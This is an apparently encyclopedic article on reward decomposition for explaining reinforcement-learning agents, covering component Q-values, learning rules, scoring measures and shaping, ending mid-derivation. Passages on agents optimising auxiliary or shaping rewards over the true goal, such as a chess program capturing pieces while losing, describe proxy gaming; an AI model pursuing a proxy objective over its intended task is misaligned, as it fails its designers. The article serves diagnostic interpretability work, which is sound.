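# Summarising which reward component governs a reinforcement-learning agent in each phase of a task

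## What a phase-by-phase summary of an agent's objectives is

A phase-by-phase summary of an agent's objectives, or phase summary, describes what a reinforcement-learning agent's choices depend on at each stage of a task. Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers often build that reward by adding several terms together, such as terms for progress, safety and saving fuel. A phase summary divides the task into phases and shows which term governs the agent's choices in each phase, and how consistently.

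An agent's behaviour alone rarely shows which reward component governs it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) that when an agent in a racing game swerves, an onlooker cannot tell whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid the penalty for a crash. The agent may swerve for one of these reasons early in the race and for the other later on.

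### The basic terms

Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a small simulated task, illustrates all the ideas needed here. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come down on a landing pad. At each time step the agent receives the state, a list of eight numbers: the craft's two coordinates, its two velocities, its tilt, its speed of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then takes one of four actions: doing nothing, or firing the main, left or right engine. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on states, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

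After every step, the agent receives a reward, a single number. The lander's reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A crash subtracts 100 points, and a safe landing adds 100.

Burning fuel costs points now and may earn a landing later, so the agent has to weigh the future. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the return as the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

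G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, a landing bonus of 100 points counts for about 37 points if it arrives 100 steps from now and about 14 if it arrives 200 steps from now. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In the simplest case, the agent estimates the Q-value of each available action and takes the one with the highest value.

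An agent can act well with a single number for each action, but that number explains very little about why it chose the action. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that loses points for being near stairs. After training, all that remains of that experience is a somewhat lower Q-value for one route than for another, with no record that the stairs were the reason.

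### Why the value splits when the reward does

The lander's reward is a sum of terms, called reward components, that an engineer can keep separate. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the same task, returns four numbers per step instead of one: landing or crash, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and a shaping reward. Designers add shaping rewards, here for things like position and speed, to guide learning well before the agent first lands.

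If the reward is a sum of components, R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a), then the Q-value is a sum too. The reason is the linearity of expectation (the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values), as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues set out in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022):

Q(s,a) = E[Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c R_c] = Σ_c E[Σ_t γᵗ R_c] = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

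Here Q_c(s,a) is the component value, which is the expected future reward from component c alone after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The assumption requires only that the components add up to the total, so each component can be any function of the state, however complicated.

Component values are calculated under the agent's policy, so the value of the fuel component reflects the fuel this agent would use on its flight, not the least fuel any flight could use. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an early design of this type, in which separate learners each supply Q-values for their own reward and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. The design reaches the best overall policy under one learning rule but not under another, in which each learner calculates values for its own reward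 alone. Learning algorithms therefore differ in whether their component values can be trusted as explanations.

The mathematics does not determine how finely to divide a reward into components. MO-Gymnasium divides the lander's reward into four, Juozapaitis and colleagues into eight, and MacGlashan and colleagues into nine. Any claim about which component governs is relative to the list of components, and a different list can change the answer. For example, shaping may outweigh everything else when counted as one component, even if each of its parts falls below the landing bonus.

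### Received, expected, decisive

Once the components are separated, one can ask which of them matters at a given moment. People easily confuse three versions of this question. Suppose the lander is close to the pad and fires its main engine when it could have done nothing. The numbers below are invented.

| Component | Received on this step | Expected after firing | Expected after doing nothing | Difference |
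|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing or crash | 0 | +60 | +58 | +2 |
| Shaping | +0.1 | +12 | +3 | +9 |
| Main-engine fuel | −0.3 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Side-engine fuel | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −0.2 | +67 | +59 | +8 |

A log of the episode shows which reward the agent is receiving, and on this step the largest entry is the fuel cost. The log would show no reward for the landing component until the final step of the flight. The reward function is no better a guide to the agent's objective. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Pacman with 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent concentrated strongly on normal pills, which score the least, because the maze holds so many of them.

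The component values show which reward the agent expects. Here it is mostly the landing reward, which accounts for 60 of the 67 points. These values are estimates and can be wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their lander's predictions for the landing component wrongly went flat near the end of the episode. The simulator waits many steps between touchdown and the landing bonus, and the state does not change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how far off the bonus was. Predictions improved markedly once the researchers added the time since the craft had stopped moving to the state. Component values also don't show when a reward will arrive. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds this information by splitting each component value by future time step.

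Which reward determines the agent's choice depends only on the differences between actions, and by that measure shaping matters most. With the landing component removed from the table, firing still scores higher than doing nothing, by 7 points to 1, but with shaping removed, doing nothing scores higher, by 56 to 55. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of a component whose value is large but nearly the same whatever the agent does, so it has little influence on which action the agent takes.

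A phase summary identifies which reward component most influenced the agent's actions in each phase of a task. Researchers have several ways of scoring this influence, and the scores can disagree, so "governing component" always means the component with the highest score on a stated measure.

### From single decisions to phases

The table is a local explanation, which means it explains why the agent chose one action in one state. A global explanation describes the whole policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, places a third target of explanation between the two, a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. Global explanations are the ones relevant to the large practical questions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) lists some of these questions: what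 an agent can do, which agent suits a given task, and when to trust a recommendation.

Explaining every decision locally doesn't give readers a usable global explanation, because there is too much to read. With eight components and three rejected actions, a full account of one lander decision takes 24 bars, so a flight of 300 steps takes 7,200 and a hundred flights take 720,000. Someone has to choose which decisions to show, and that choice strongly affects what readers learn about the agent. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022) observe in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that researchers studying local explanations usually make this global choice without saying so. In their own experiment with 133 participants, the choice of game situations to show mattered more than whether the images included a local explanation (a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that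 the agent's network responds to).

Septon and colleagues combined the two levels by showing bar charts of component values for five or eight selected states per agent. The charts helped people rank the agent's priorities. But a ranking for the whole agent does not show when each priority applies, and even eight states cannot show whether a priority held between them.

The obvious shortcut is to average the strength of each source of reward over an entire trajectory. Alabdulkarim and colleagues call this an aggregated explanation and use it to compare the agent's route with one that a user proposes. The average suits that comparison, but it can suggest a steady mixture of objectives when the agent actually switches from one to another.

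There is little prior work on this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) called explanations of longer-term behaviour important but less studied, and *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) still describes explanation methods for agents with several objectives as scarce.

A finished phase summary might read as follows (again with invented figures):

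> Over 200 flights, each reward component was scored by how much more of it the chosen action was expected to bring than the second-best action. During *descent*, from the start to one craft-length above the pad, the position reward governs 78% of decisions (64% to 90% in individual flights). During *approach*, from there to the first leg contact, the velocity reward governs 85% (71% to 93%). During *touchdown*, from first contact to rest, main-engine fuel governs 52% and the landing bonus 41%, so neither clearly governs the phase. The change from position to velocity takes fewer than ten steps in 188 flights. In 41 flights, the tilt reward governs for three to eight steps during descent before the position reward takes over again. The exceptions are nine flights, all of which began with a hard push to the left, in which the crash penalty governs throughout.

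The ranges in brackets show how much the flights vary. Without them, 78% could mean that all flights are similar, or that most are pure position-seeking and a few are entirely different. A switch is a change of governing component between neighbouring decisions that lasts longer than noise would. The tilt episodes are short switches that reverse after a few steps. They take up very little of the flight but may well be what a safety engineer most wants to see.

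MacGlashan and colleagues published something close to this for a single episode of a two-legged robot walking over obstacles. They plotted the influence of each reward component at every step. The reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling except at two moments. At the first, the robot was about to topple into a pit, and the forward reward became dominant again once the robot had steadied itself. After the second, the robot got stuck and the falling penalty remained dominant, so the robot stood still rather than fall. The plot is persuasive, but it covers one trajectory of one agent, and a person had to look at it. A phase summary has to show, for example, how often such moments occur over hundreds of episodes.

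### What it is used for

One use of a phase-by-phase summary is to find out that an auxiliary reward has taken over. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even if it loses the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a milder case in their lander. In a state near the pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should be the main concern, the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad governed the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing. They report that other decision points generally looked the same. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own lander, where the position, angle and velocity rewards kept a large average influence, and they suspected that the agent relied too much on shaping. However, their averages are taken over the course of training, so they do not show in which part of a flight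 the agent relies on shaping. Relying on shaping is also not a failure in itself. The lander that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined came down safely and consistently, presumably because its shaping rewards guided it towards the pad. It would be worth testing whether it would still land if they guided it elsewhere.

A phase summary can also reveal that safety stops influencing the agent's choices late in a task. In the near-pad example, if the other decision points really were alike, crash avoidance had little influence at any stage, although the near-pad decision alone could look like a late decline. A safety component that is weak throughout may need more weight, while one that loses its influence only in the last phase suggests a problem with that phase, such as too little training experience there. A low safety score can also be harmless. When every available action is equally safe,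 the safety component cannot affect the choice between them, however large the penalty for an accident.

Priorities can also differ between equivalent situations. A lander drifting in from the left faces the mirror image of the task it faces from the right, and the reward treats both sides alike, so the same component should govern on both. If tilt governs on one side and fuel on the other, the agent has probably learned the two cases unequally. The engineer should check the simulator first, though. Gymnasium lists a known bug in which the lander's side thrusters shift position with the craft's orientation, producing an orientation-dependent torque. Two situations that look equivalent on the screen may therefore not be quite equivalent in the physics.

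## Learning a separate value for each reward component

An ordinary Q-value combines rewards into a single number that cannot be split into its parts afterwards, as Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove a related result in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, using a small task in which two routes both earn 2 points. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent will take, so one cannot infer the route from the value.

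Engineers have to record the reward components separately and train a value for each, either while the agent learns or after it has finished learning. In both cases, the values should describe the policy the agent actually follows.

### Three update rules

Q-learning, the standard method for agents with a short list of actions, improves its estimates after every step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The algorithm then moves its estimate of Q(s,a) a little way towards a target, r + γQ(s′,a′), which combines the reward just received with the current estimate of everything that follows. With separate components, each has its own estimate and its own target:

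Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s,a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. Juozapaitis and colleagues write three algorithms in this form. All three act on the sum of the component values and differ only in the next action a′ they use in the target.

| Rule | Next action a′ in the target for component c | What Q_c comes to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The action with the highest Q_c(s′,a) | Reward from c if the agent pursued c alone from the next step on |
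| drSARSA (decomposed-reward SARSA) | The action the agent actually takes in s′, random ones included | Reward from c under the policy that explores during training |
| drQ (decomposed-reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′,a) | Reward from c under the policy that always takes the best action for the sum |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain an agent's behaviour. A network can learn a separate value function for each component more quickly because one component often depends on only a few features of the state. They state that the sum of HRA's values differs from the optimal Q-value and generally does not lead to the optimal policy. Their agent for the video game Ms. Pac-Man used another variant, whose component values describe a player moving at random.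 It scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player, which is evidence that such values can guide good play but not that they describe that play correctly.

In HRA, each component's value assumes that the agent will go on to maximise that component's reward alone, and these assumptions can conflict. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show this in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that can either stay where it is or go to one of two goals, which ends the episode. Suppose each goal is worth 10 points and γ is 0.9. Going to either goal has a value of 10. Staying has a value of 9 for each component, because the agent could still go to that component's goal on the next step. The sum is 18, so the agent stays, and the same calculation keeps it there on every later step. With equal rewards, this happens whenever γ exceeds 0.5. In a maze game with fruit and ghosts, Laroche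 and colleagues saw an agent of this kind, with γ = 0.9, go straight to the middle of the maze and stop there until a ghost came close.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same fault in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate the component values exactly. The agent loses 10 points at a cliff, gains 10 for a gold bar, and gains 1 or 15 for the two treasures. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure. The HRA agent reaches the cell directly below that treasure, then moves right into a wall and stays there until the episode runs out.

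The agent stays at the wall because HRA's values for bumping into it include both the treasure and the gold among the cliffs, although no single route collects both in the way those values imply. Moving up collects the treasure and ends the episode, so it brings no gold. Bumping into the wall leaves both available and delays the treasure by one step, which lowers the treasure component's value by only 0.15 points (15 × 0.99 = 14.85). Even a small expectation of gold outweighs that loss. A phase summary built on these values would report that gold matters in the last phase, even though the agent never collects any.

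Over five training runs, Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the learned component values with the exact values of each agent's current policy. The error fell almost to zero for neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA. In *Lunar Lander*, the HRA agent learned to crash, and its values were higher for doing nothing than for firing the engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. HRA values can still be used to explain agents that perform well. Septon and colleagues used them in a user study and checked in one of their environments that HRA learned about as well as an agent without decomposition, but this check did not test whether the bars shown to participants matched the agent's behaviour.

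drSARSA avoids incompatible futures because every component uses the same next action, the one the agent takes. Russell and Zimdars introduced the design. Its weakness is that a learning agent explores by acting at random some of the time, while engineers usually switch exploration off when they put the agent to use. Imagine an agent that walks beside a cliff and, with probability 0.1, picks one of four directions at random. It steps off the edge on 2.5% of steps. With a 10-point penalty and γ = 0.99, ten steps along the edge give the cliff component a value of about −2, even though the agent without exploration would never fall. Less exploration does not solve the problem, because the algorithm also has to learn the values of actions the agent rejects, and it learns those only by trying them. The effect can be small in practice, as drSARSA's low error in Cliffworld suggests.

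### What drQ guarantees

drQ first finds the action that is best for the sum and then uses that action in every component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that it converges. In words, the theorem says that if the algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every state and action, updates every entry infinitely often, and lowers the learning rate at a suitable pace, then with probability 1 each component value converges to the reward that component really brings under the optimal policy. The sum converges to the optimal Q-value.

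The sum of the component values converges by the standard theory of Q-learning. Laroche and colleagues argued that when all components use the action that is best for the sum, adding up their equations gives the ordinary equation for the optimal Q-value. They required every component to receive the full state, because part of the state does not always determine which action the whole agent will choose.

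Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. Proofs for Q-learning usually rely on each update shrinking the distance to the correct values. Early in drQ's training, there appears to be no such guarantee for a single component, because its target depends on the agent's current best action, which changes as the other components' estimates change. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the guarantee does hold after a finite number of updates, and that the component estimates then converge to the correct values.

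If two actions tie for the highest total value, one may earn its reward from progress and the other from safety. An optimal policy can choose either, so the component values are uniquely defined only under a fixed tie-breaking rule. Near-ties cause a similar problem in practice, because a small estimation error can change which action the agent prefers and therefore which future the component values describe.

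Most tasks have far too many states for a table. drDQN, the neural-network version of drQ, stores past steps in a memory and trains the network on random batches of them to match the drQ target for each component. The theorem does not cover drDQN. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives the targets of HRA and of a later method that uses the best action for the sum. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum applies to one component or to the total. Anyone relying on published component values should check which version the code uses.

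Each component also needs its own error term during training. Towers and colleagues, who split Q-values by future time step, found that a network trained only to get the sum right did not learn the correct parts. This is unsurprising because many different sets of parts have the same sum.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action may be a list of motor forces, which leaves too many possible actions to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods handle this by training a policy (the actor) that outputs an action alongside a Q-function (the critic) that scores it. MacGlashan and colleagues decompose the critic by giving it one output per reward component. They train each output with the algorithm's usual update and that component's reward, then add up the outputs when they improve the policy.

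They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method, to produce SAC-D. SAC adds a bonus for entropy, meaning unpredictability in the agent's choice of action, to keep the policy from settling too early on one way of acting. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward component. An account of the agent's choices that omits it will not add up to the value that the policy was trained to maximise.

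SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets, because an agent that seeks high estimates tends to find overestimates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component can produce a total that neither critic predicted. Suppose the first critic predicts +50 for forward progress and −20 for falling, a total of 30, while the second predicts +45 and −10, a total of 35. The lower estimates are +45 and −20, which total 25. SAC-D instead uses all the components from the critic with the lower total, here +50 and −20.

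MacGlashan and colleagues compared these designs with SAC on eight simulated tasks, including *Lunar Lander* and several walking robots, using settings that other researchers had tuned for SAC. The naive version, which took the minimum for each component separately, did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D came close to SAC on most tasks. A third version added CAGrad, which reconciles conflicting updates when one network learns several things at once. This version slightly outperformed SAC overall, but with a wider spread of scores.

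SAC-D's one large failure was on Ant, a four-legged robot. MacGlashan and colleagues traced it to rare episodes that ended early. An early end cuts off all future rewards and penalties at once, which makes each component's prediction far off. They suggest that SAC may be less affected because rewards and penalties partly cancel in the single total it predicts. In a version of Ant that never ended early, SAC-D and SAC performed much more alike. CAGrad also fixed the problem on the original task, but it is slow. On the hardest walking task, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26. Decomposition therefore need not reduce performance, though an engineer should also train an ordinary agent for comparison.

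SAC-D's component values share a limitation with drSARSA's. SAC-D randomly samples the next action in its target from the policy, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues evaluated their agents using the policy's average action. If the policy is still quite random at the end of training, the values describe a less capable agent than the one evaluated.

### Explaining a finished agent

Many agents have already been trained on a single total reward. An engineer can freeze such an agent's policy π and learn the component values for it, which is called policy evaluation. The target becomes r_c + γQ_c(s′,π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the frozen policy takes in s′. The formula has no maximum over actions, so the component values are all computed for the same future behaviour. The procedure needs no access to the agent's internals. Yau and colleagues' impossibility result does not rule this out, because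 the engineer now has new data as well as the old Q-values.

The data must include actions that the agent would not choose, because explanations usually compare the chosen action with an alternative. One way to collect such data is to let the agent run, occasionally force a different action, and then hand control back. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* used exploratory data of this kind for a simulated taxi that had to manage its fuel. The researchers first trained a near-optimal policy and then learned to predict, for each action and future step, the probability of events such as refuelling or dropping off the passenger. Measured against the exact probabilities, which they could calculate, the mean squared errors were tiny, between about 0.000004 and 0.0006. However, the largest errors in probability reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78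 for actions it did not. Such errors would barely affect an average over many states, but a summary designed to find rare moments might select exactly the states where they occur.

An engineer who can save and reload the simulator can analyse individual decisions more reliably, though more slowly, by returning to the state and forcing each action in turn. For each action, the frozen policy finishes the episode many times, and the engineer averages the reward from each component.

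Policy evaluation shows what the agent's actions lead to, which may differ from the agent's own estimates. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. The player overestimated its risk of going bust and so stopped drawing cards too early. Accurate component values for that player would show that another card was often the better choice, but would not explain why it stopped. The newly learned values cannot explain a choice unless their sum is highest for the chosen action, so it is worth counting how often this is the case.

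Another option is to retrain the agent. Towers and colleagues started from trained Atari agents and taught new networks to output decomposed values, using a training term that kept the new policy close to the old one. The new agents scored almost as well as the originals, but similar scores don't guarantee similar decisions. An engineer who has to explain the original agent should therefore freeze it instead of retraining it.

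### Agents without a Q-function

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which is common in robotics, adjust the policy directly. Their critic usually predicts only the value of a state, V(s), without saying how that value depends on the next action. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes a PPO critic with one output per reward component. After each step it gives a component-wise surprise:

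δ_c = r_c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

A weighted sum of these over the following steps gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out for component c than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The estimate comes from a single run, so luck affects it, and it covers only the action the agent took. An engineer can see that braking turned out well for safety, but not how accelerating would have turned out. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the component predictions are less closely tied to the policy's decisions when a method improves its policy from observed returns. Their influence measure, which estimates how far removing a component would shift the action, also requires a Q-function.

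Rescaling can also stop the component values from adding up to what the policy is trained on. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm, using separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and foot contacts. It normalises each critic's advantage to a similar scale before adding them, so a component with small rewards can influence the policy as much as one with large rewards. Using component values in their original units would therefore give a wrong account of what drove the training.

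Some agents take the weights of their objectives as an input, so that a user can ask for more speed or more caution. Changing the weights changes how the agent behaves, which changes its component values even though the component rewards stay the same. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore feeds the weights to the critic too. A phase summary of such an agent holds only for one setting of the weights. Likewise, SAC-D's component values can be re-added under new weights, but they do not predict how the agent would behave after retraining with those weights.

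For most of these agents, freezing the policy and learning a Q-function for each reward component makes it possible to compare actions again, although the agent never used these Q-values to choose its actions.

### Checking the component values

Three checks can catch bad component values before they are used in a summary. The first is whether the values add up to the total. This check is useful only if the total comes from another source, such as a separately trained Q-function or observed returns. HRA defines its total as the sum of its component values, so they always add up to it, even though that total is wrong.

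The second check compares each component's prediction at every step of a recorded episode with the total discounted reward that component delivered from then on. This exposed the flat landing predictions in the lander of MacGlashan and colleagues. To measure the fix, they trained one model with the original state and one with the time at rest added, both on 2,000 flights, then tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. Adding the time at rest cut the root-mean-square error from 5.61 points to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.521 to 0.996. Predictions for the rest of the flight were already good, so an error figure for whole flights could easily have hidden the problem. The comparison should therefore cover each phase separately. It should also include some episodes with forced actions, since ordinary recordings test only the actions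 the agent prefers.

The third check is whether each value has a possible sign, since a component that only subtracts points cannot have a positive value. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their HRA lander had learned large positive values for penalties. They traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It could produce small positive values early in training, which then entered the targets for later updates and grew. In MacGlashan and colleagues' lander, the crash component's value drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land, most noticeably when the memory of past steps was small.

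Their remedy was to cap the crash target at zero,

y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γQ_crash(s′,a′))

and to add a training penalty for any positive prediction. The predictions stayed negative, and the agent learned to land as well as before. The cap suits only components whose reward never changes sign. They applied it to crashes, fuel and the landing bonus, and left the shaping rewards alone. Once the cap is in place, a correct sign is no longer evidence that the value is right, so the comparison with observed returns has to carry that burden.

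## Scoring which component decided a single action

Once every reward component has its own value, an engineer can score how much each one mattered to a decision. Four scores are common, and the choice of score can change which component appears to have decided an action. In an example with invented numbers, a delivery vehicle chooses between two actions, and its reward is the sum of progress, safety and fuel.

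| | Progress | Safety | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chosen action | 50 | 5 | −2 | 53 |
| Value of the alternative | 52 | −3 | −1 | 48 |
| Value share | 87.7% | 8.8% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Action difference | −2 | +8 | −1 | +5 |
| Lead of the chosen action without this component | +7 | −3 | +6 | |

Value share is a component's fraction of what the agent expects from the chosen action a:

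share_c = |Q_c(s,a)| / Σ_k |Q_k(s,a)|

The absolute values matter when components cancel. If one component is worth +50 and another −49, the total is 1, and without absolute values the first component's share would be 5,000%. Value share is easy to compute because it needs no alternative action, and a study of air-combat agents relies on it. In the table, progress has an 88% share, but it cannot be the reason for the choice because the alternative action has a higher progress value.

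The action difference compares the chosen action a with an alternative b:

Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of these differences a reward difference explanation (RDX) and draw it as a bar chart. The bars add up to the chosen action's lead, here 5 points. Safety is the only component in the chosen action's favour. Saulières writes that looking at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise is enough to understand a choice. For the vehicle, this is true only if one looks at the differences rather than the values.

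An RDX with many bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX). Let d be the sum of all the chosen action's disadvantages, without their minus signs. The MSX is the smallest set of advantages that together exceed d:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M with Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

One finds MSX⁺ by adding up the advantages from the largest down and stopping once the sum exceeds d. Here d is 3, so safety's 8 points are enough. A companion set, MSX⁻, shows why every member of MSX⁺ is necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh MSX⁺ if MSX⁺ lost its smallest member. Safety is the only member of MSX⁺ here, so without it any single disadvantage would be enough, and the rule picks the largest, progress.

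Influence measures how much the choice would change if a component were removed from the sum. With two actions, removing component c changes the chosen action's lead from 5 to 5 − Δ_c. The lead becomes negative, reversing the choice, only when safety is removed.

MSX and influence agree here, but MSX tests whether an advantage is sufficient, and influence tests whether it is necessary. A component forms the MSX by itself if its advantage alone outweighs all the disadvantages. Removing a component reverses the choice if the other advantages could not outweigh the disadvantages without it. With differences of +6, +6 and −8, both advantages are necessary but neither is sufficient. Changing the −8 to −3 makes each advantage sufficient and neither necessary.

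### Large values that change nothing

Value share is most misleading when a component contributes much the same value whatever the agent does next. Several of the walking robots that MacGlashan and colleagues tested receive a constant bonus for staying healthy. For a robot that never falls, a bonus of 1 point per step adds up to a discounted total of 100 points at γ = 0.99. That total is the same for every action that does not lead to a fall, so the bonus hardly affects the choice between those actions.

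Potential-based shaping is the extreme case. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is, and adds this reward to every step:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that other additions may change it unless one makes further assumptions about the task. The reason is visible in the sum over an episode of N steps, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out:

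Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Each step adds the next state's potential, and the following step subtracts it. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The same holds for an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Since s_0 is the state s in which the agent is about to act, the shaping component's value is −Φ(s) for every action and every policy.

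Suppose the delivery vehicle also receives such a shaping reward, and its current state has a potential of −300. Shaping then adds 300 points to the value of both actions. Its value share is 84%, while progress falls to 14% and safety to 1.4%, even though shaping contributes exactly zero to the difference between the actions. A log of received rewards would be just as misleading, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is rarely zero on a single step.

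*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) likewise states that shaping shifts every optimal Q-value by −Φ(s). The shift also leaves exploration unchanged if the agent chooses actions by the differences between Q-values, as the usual methods do. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a Q-learning agent with this shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Shaping of this kind can therefore speed up learning, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another.

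A purely potential-based component can also help test the learned component values. Its true difference between actions in the same state is zero, so any difference in its learned values is an estimation error. If these errors reach 5 points, an engineer should hesitate to explain a decision by a 3-point advantage in another component.

The cancellation depends on how the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. The shaped agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the worthless one whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that after the final state,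 there is no further step on which to subtract its potential.

### Why shaping can govern the lander

Lunar Lander's shaping reward looks like a difference in potential, so one might expect it to have no effect on the agent's choices. The source code of plangym, a library with a faster version of the lander, shows why it does. The potential is

Φ(s) = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × |tilt| + 10 × (legs on the ground)

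and each step pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The discount rate γ is missing, so with γ = 0.99 the potentials no longer cancel. If K is the last step that pays shaping, the discounted sum is

−Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{K−1} γ^{t−1}Φ(s_t) + γ^{K−1}Φ(s_K)

The middle term gives the agent a reward equal to 1% of its current potential on every step. These small rewards add up. If the potential stays 50 points lower in one flight than in another for the next 100 steps, the agent loses about 32 points, nearly the value of a landing bonus 100 steps away.

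The last term remains because the code replaces the final step's reward with +100 or −100 instead of cancelling the potential, so the shaping component's value depends on where the craft lands. A craft at rest on the pad, upright and with both legs down, has a potential of +20, while one that has settled at the same height halfway to the edge of the screen has about −30.

The code gives the landing bonus to a craft that comes to rest anywhere, on or off the pad. Only shaping directly rewards landing on the pad. If an engineer corrected shaping to the potential-based form, the agent's main remaining reason to aim for the pad would be that the ground there is flat.

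Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping almost entirely governed their landers' decisions, both with drDQN and with the neural-network version of drSARSA. The crash penalty, landing bonus and fuel costs had hardly any influence. The team took this as a warning, since a designer ultimately wants the agent to pursue the environment's own reward. The warning is fair for speed and tilt, which are only means to a safe landing, but less so for distance from the pad, which is part of the task. The evidence is informal, since they show the MSX only for the near-pad decision and give no count of the others.

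MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern, which provides some independent support because their lander had continuous actions and they measured influence, averaged over ten training runs, instead of MSX. Crash influence started high and then fell, which they interpret as the agent first learning to avoid crashes.

A competent agent is also likely to have a low crash score because it can recover from a single wrong action, which lasts only a fiftieth of a second in plangym's code. The expected crash penalty is therefore nearly the same for all four actions. The penalty may still have been essential for learning to fly that well, but a score based on single decisions cannot show this.

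### Influence when actions are continuous

MacGlashan and colleagues start from a definition of influence that does cover what the agent learned. The optimal influence of component c is the distance between the best policy's action and the action of the best policy for a reward without c:

I*_c(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*_{¬c}(s)‖

To calculate it, one would have to train a new agent for every component. They therefore make two approximations. They first keep the component values of the current policy and compare only the next action:

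I_c(s) = ‖argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_{¬c}(s,a)‖

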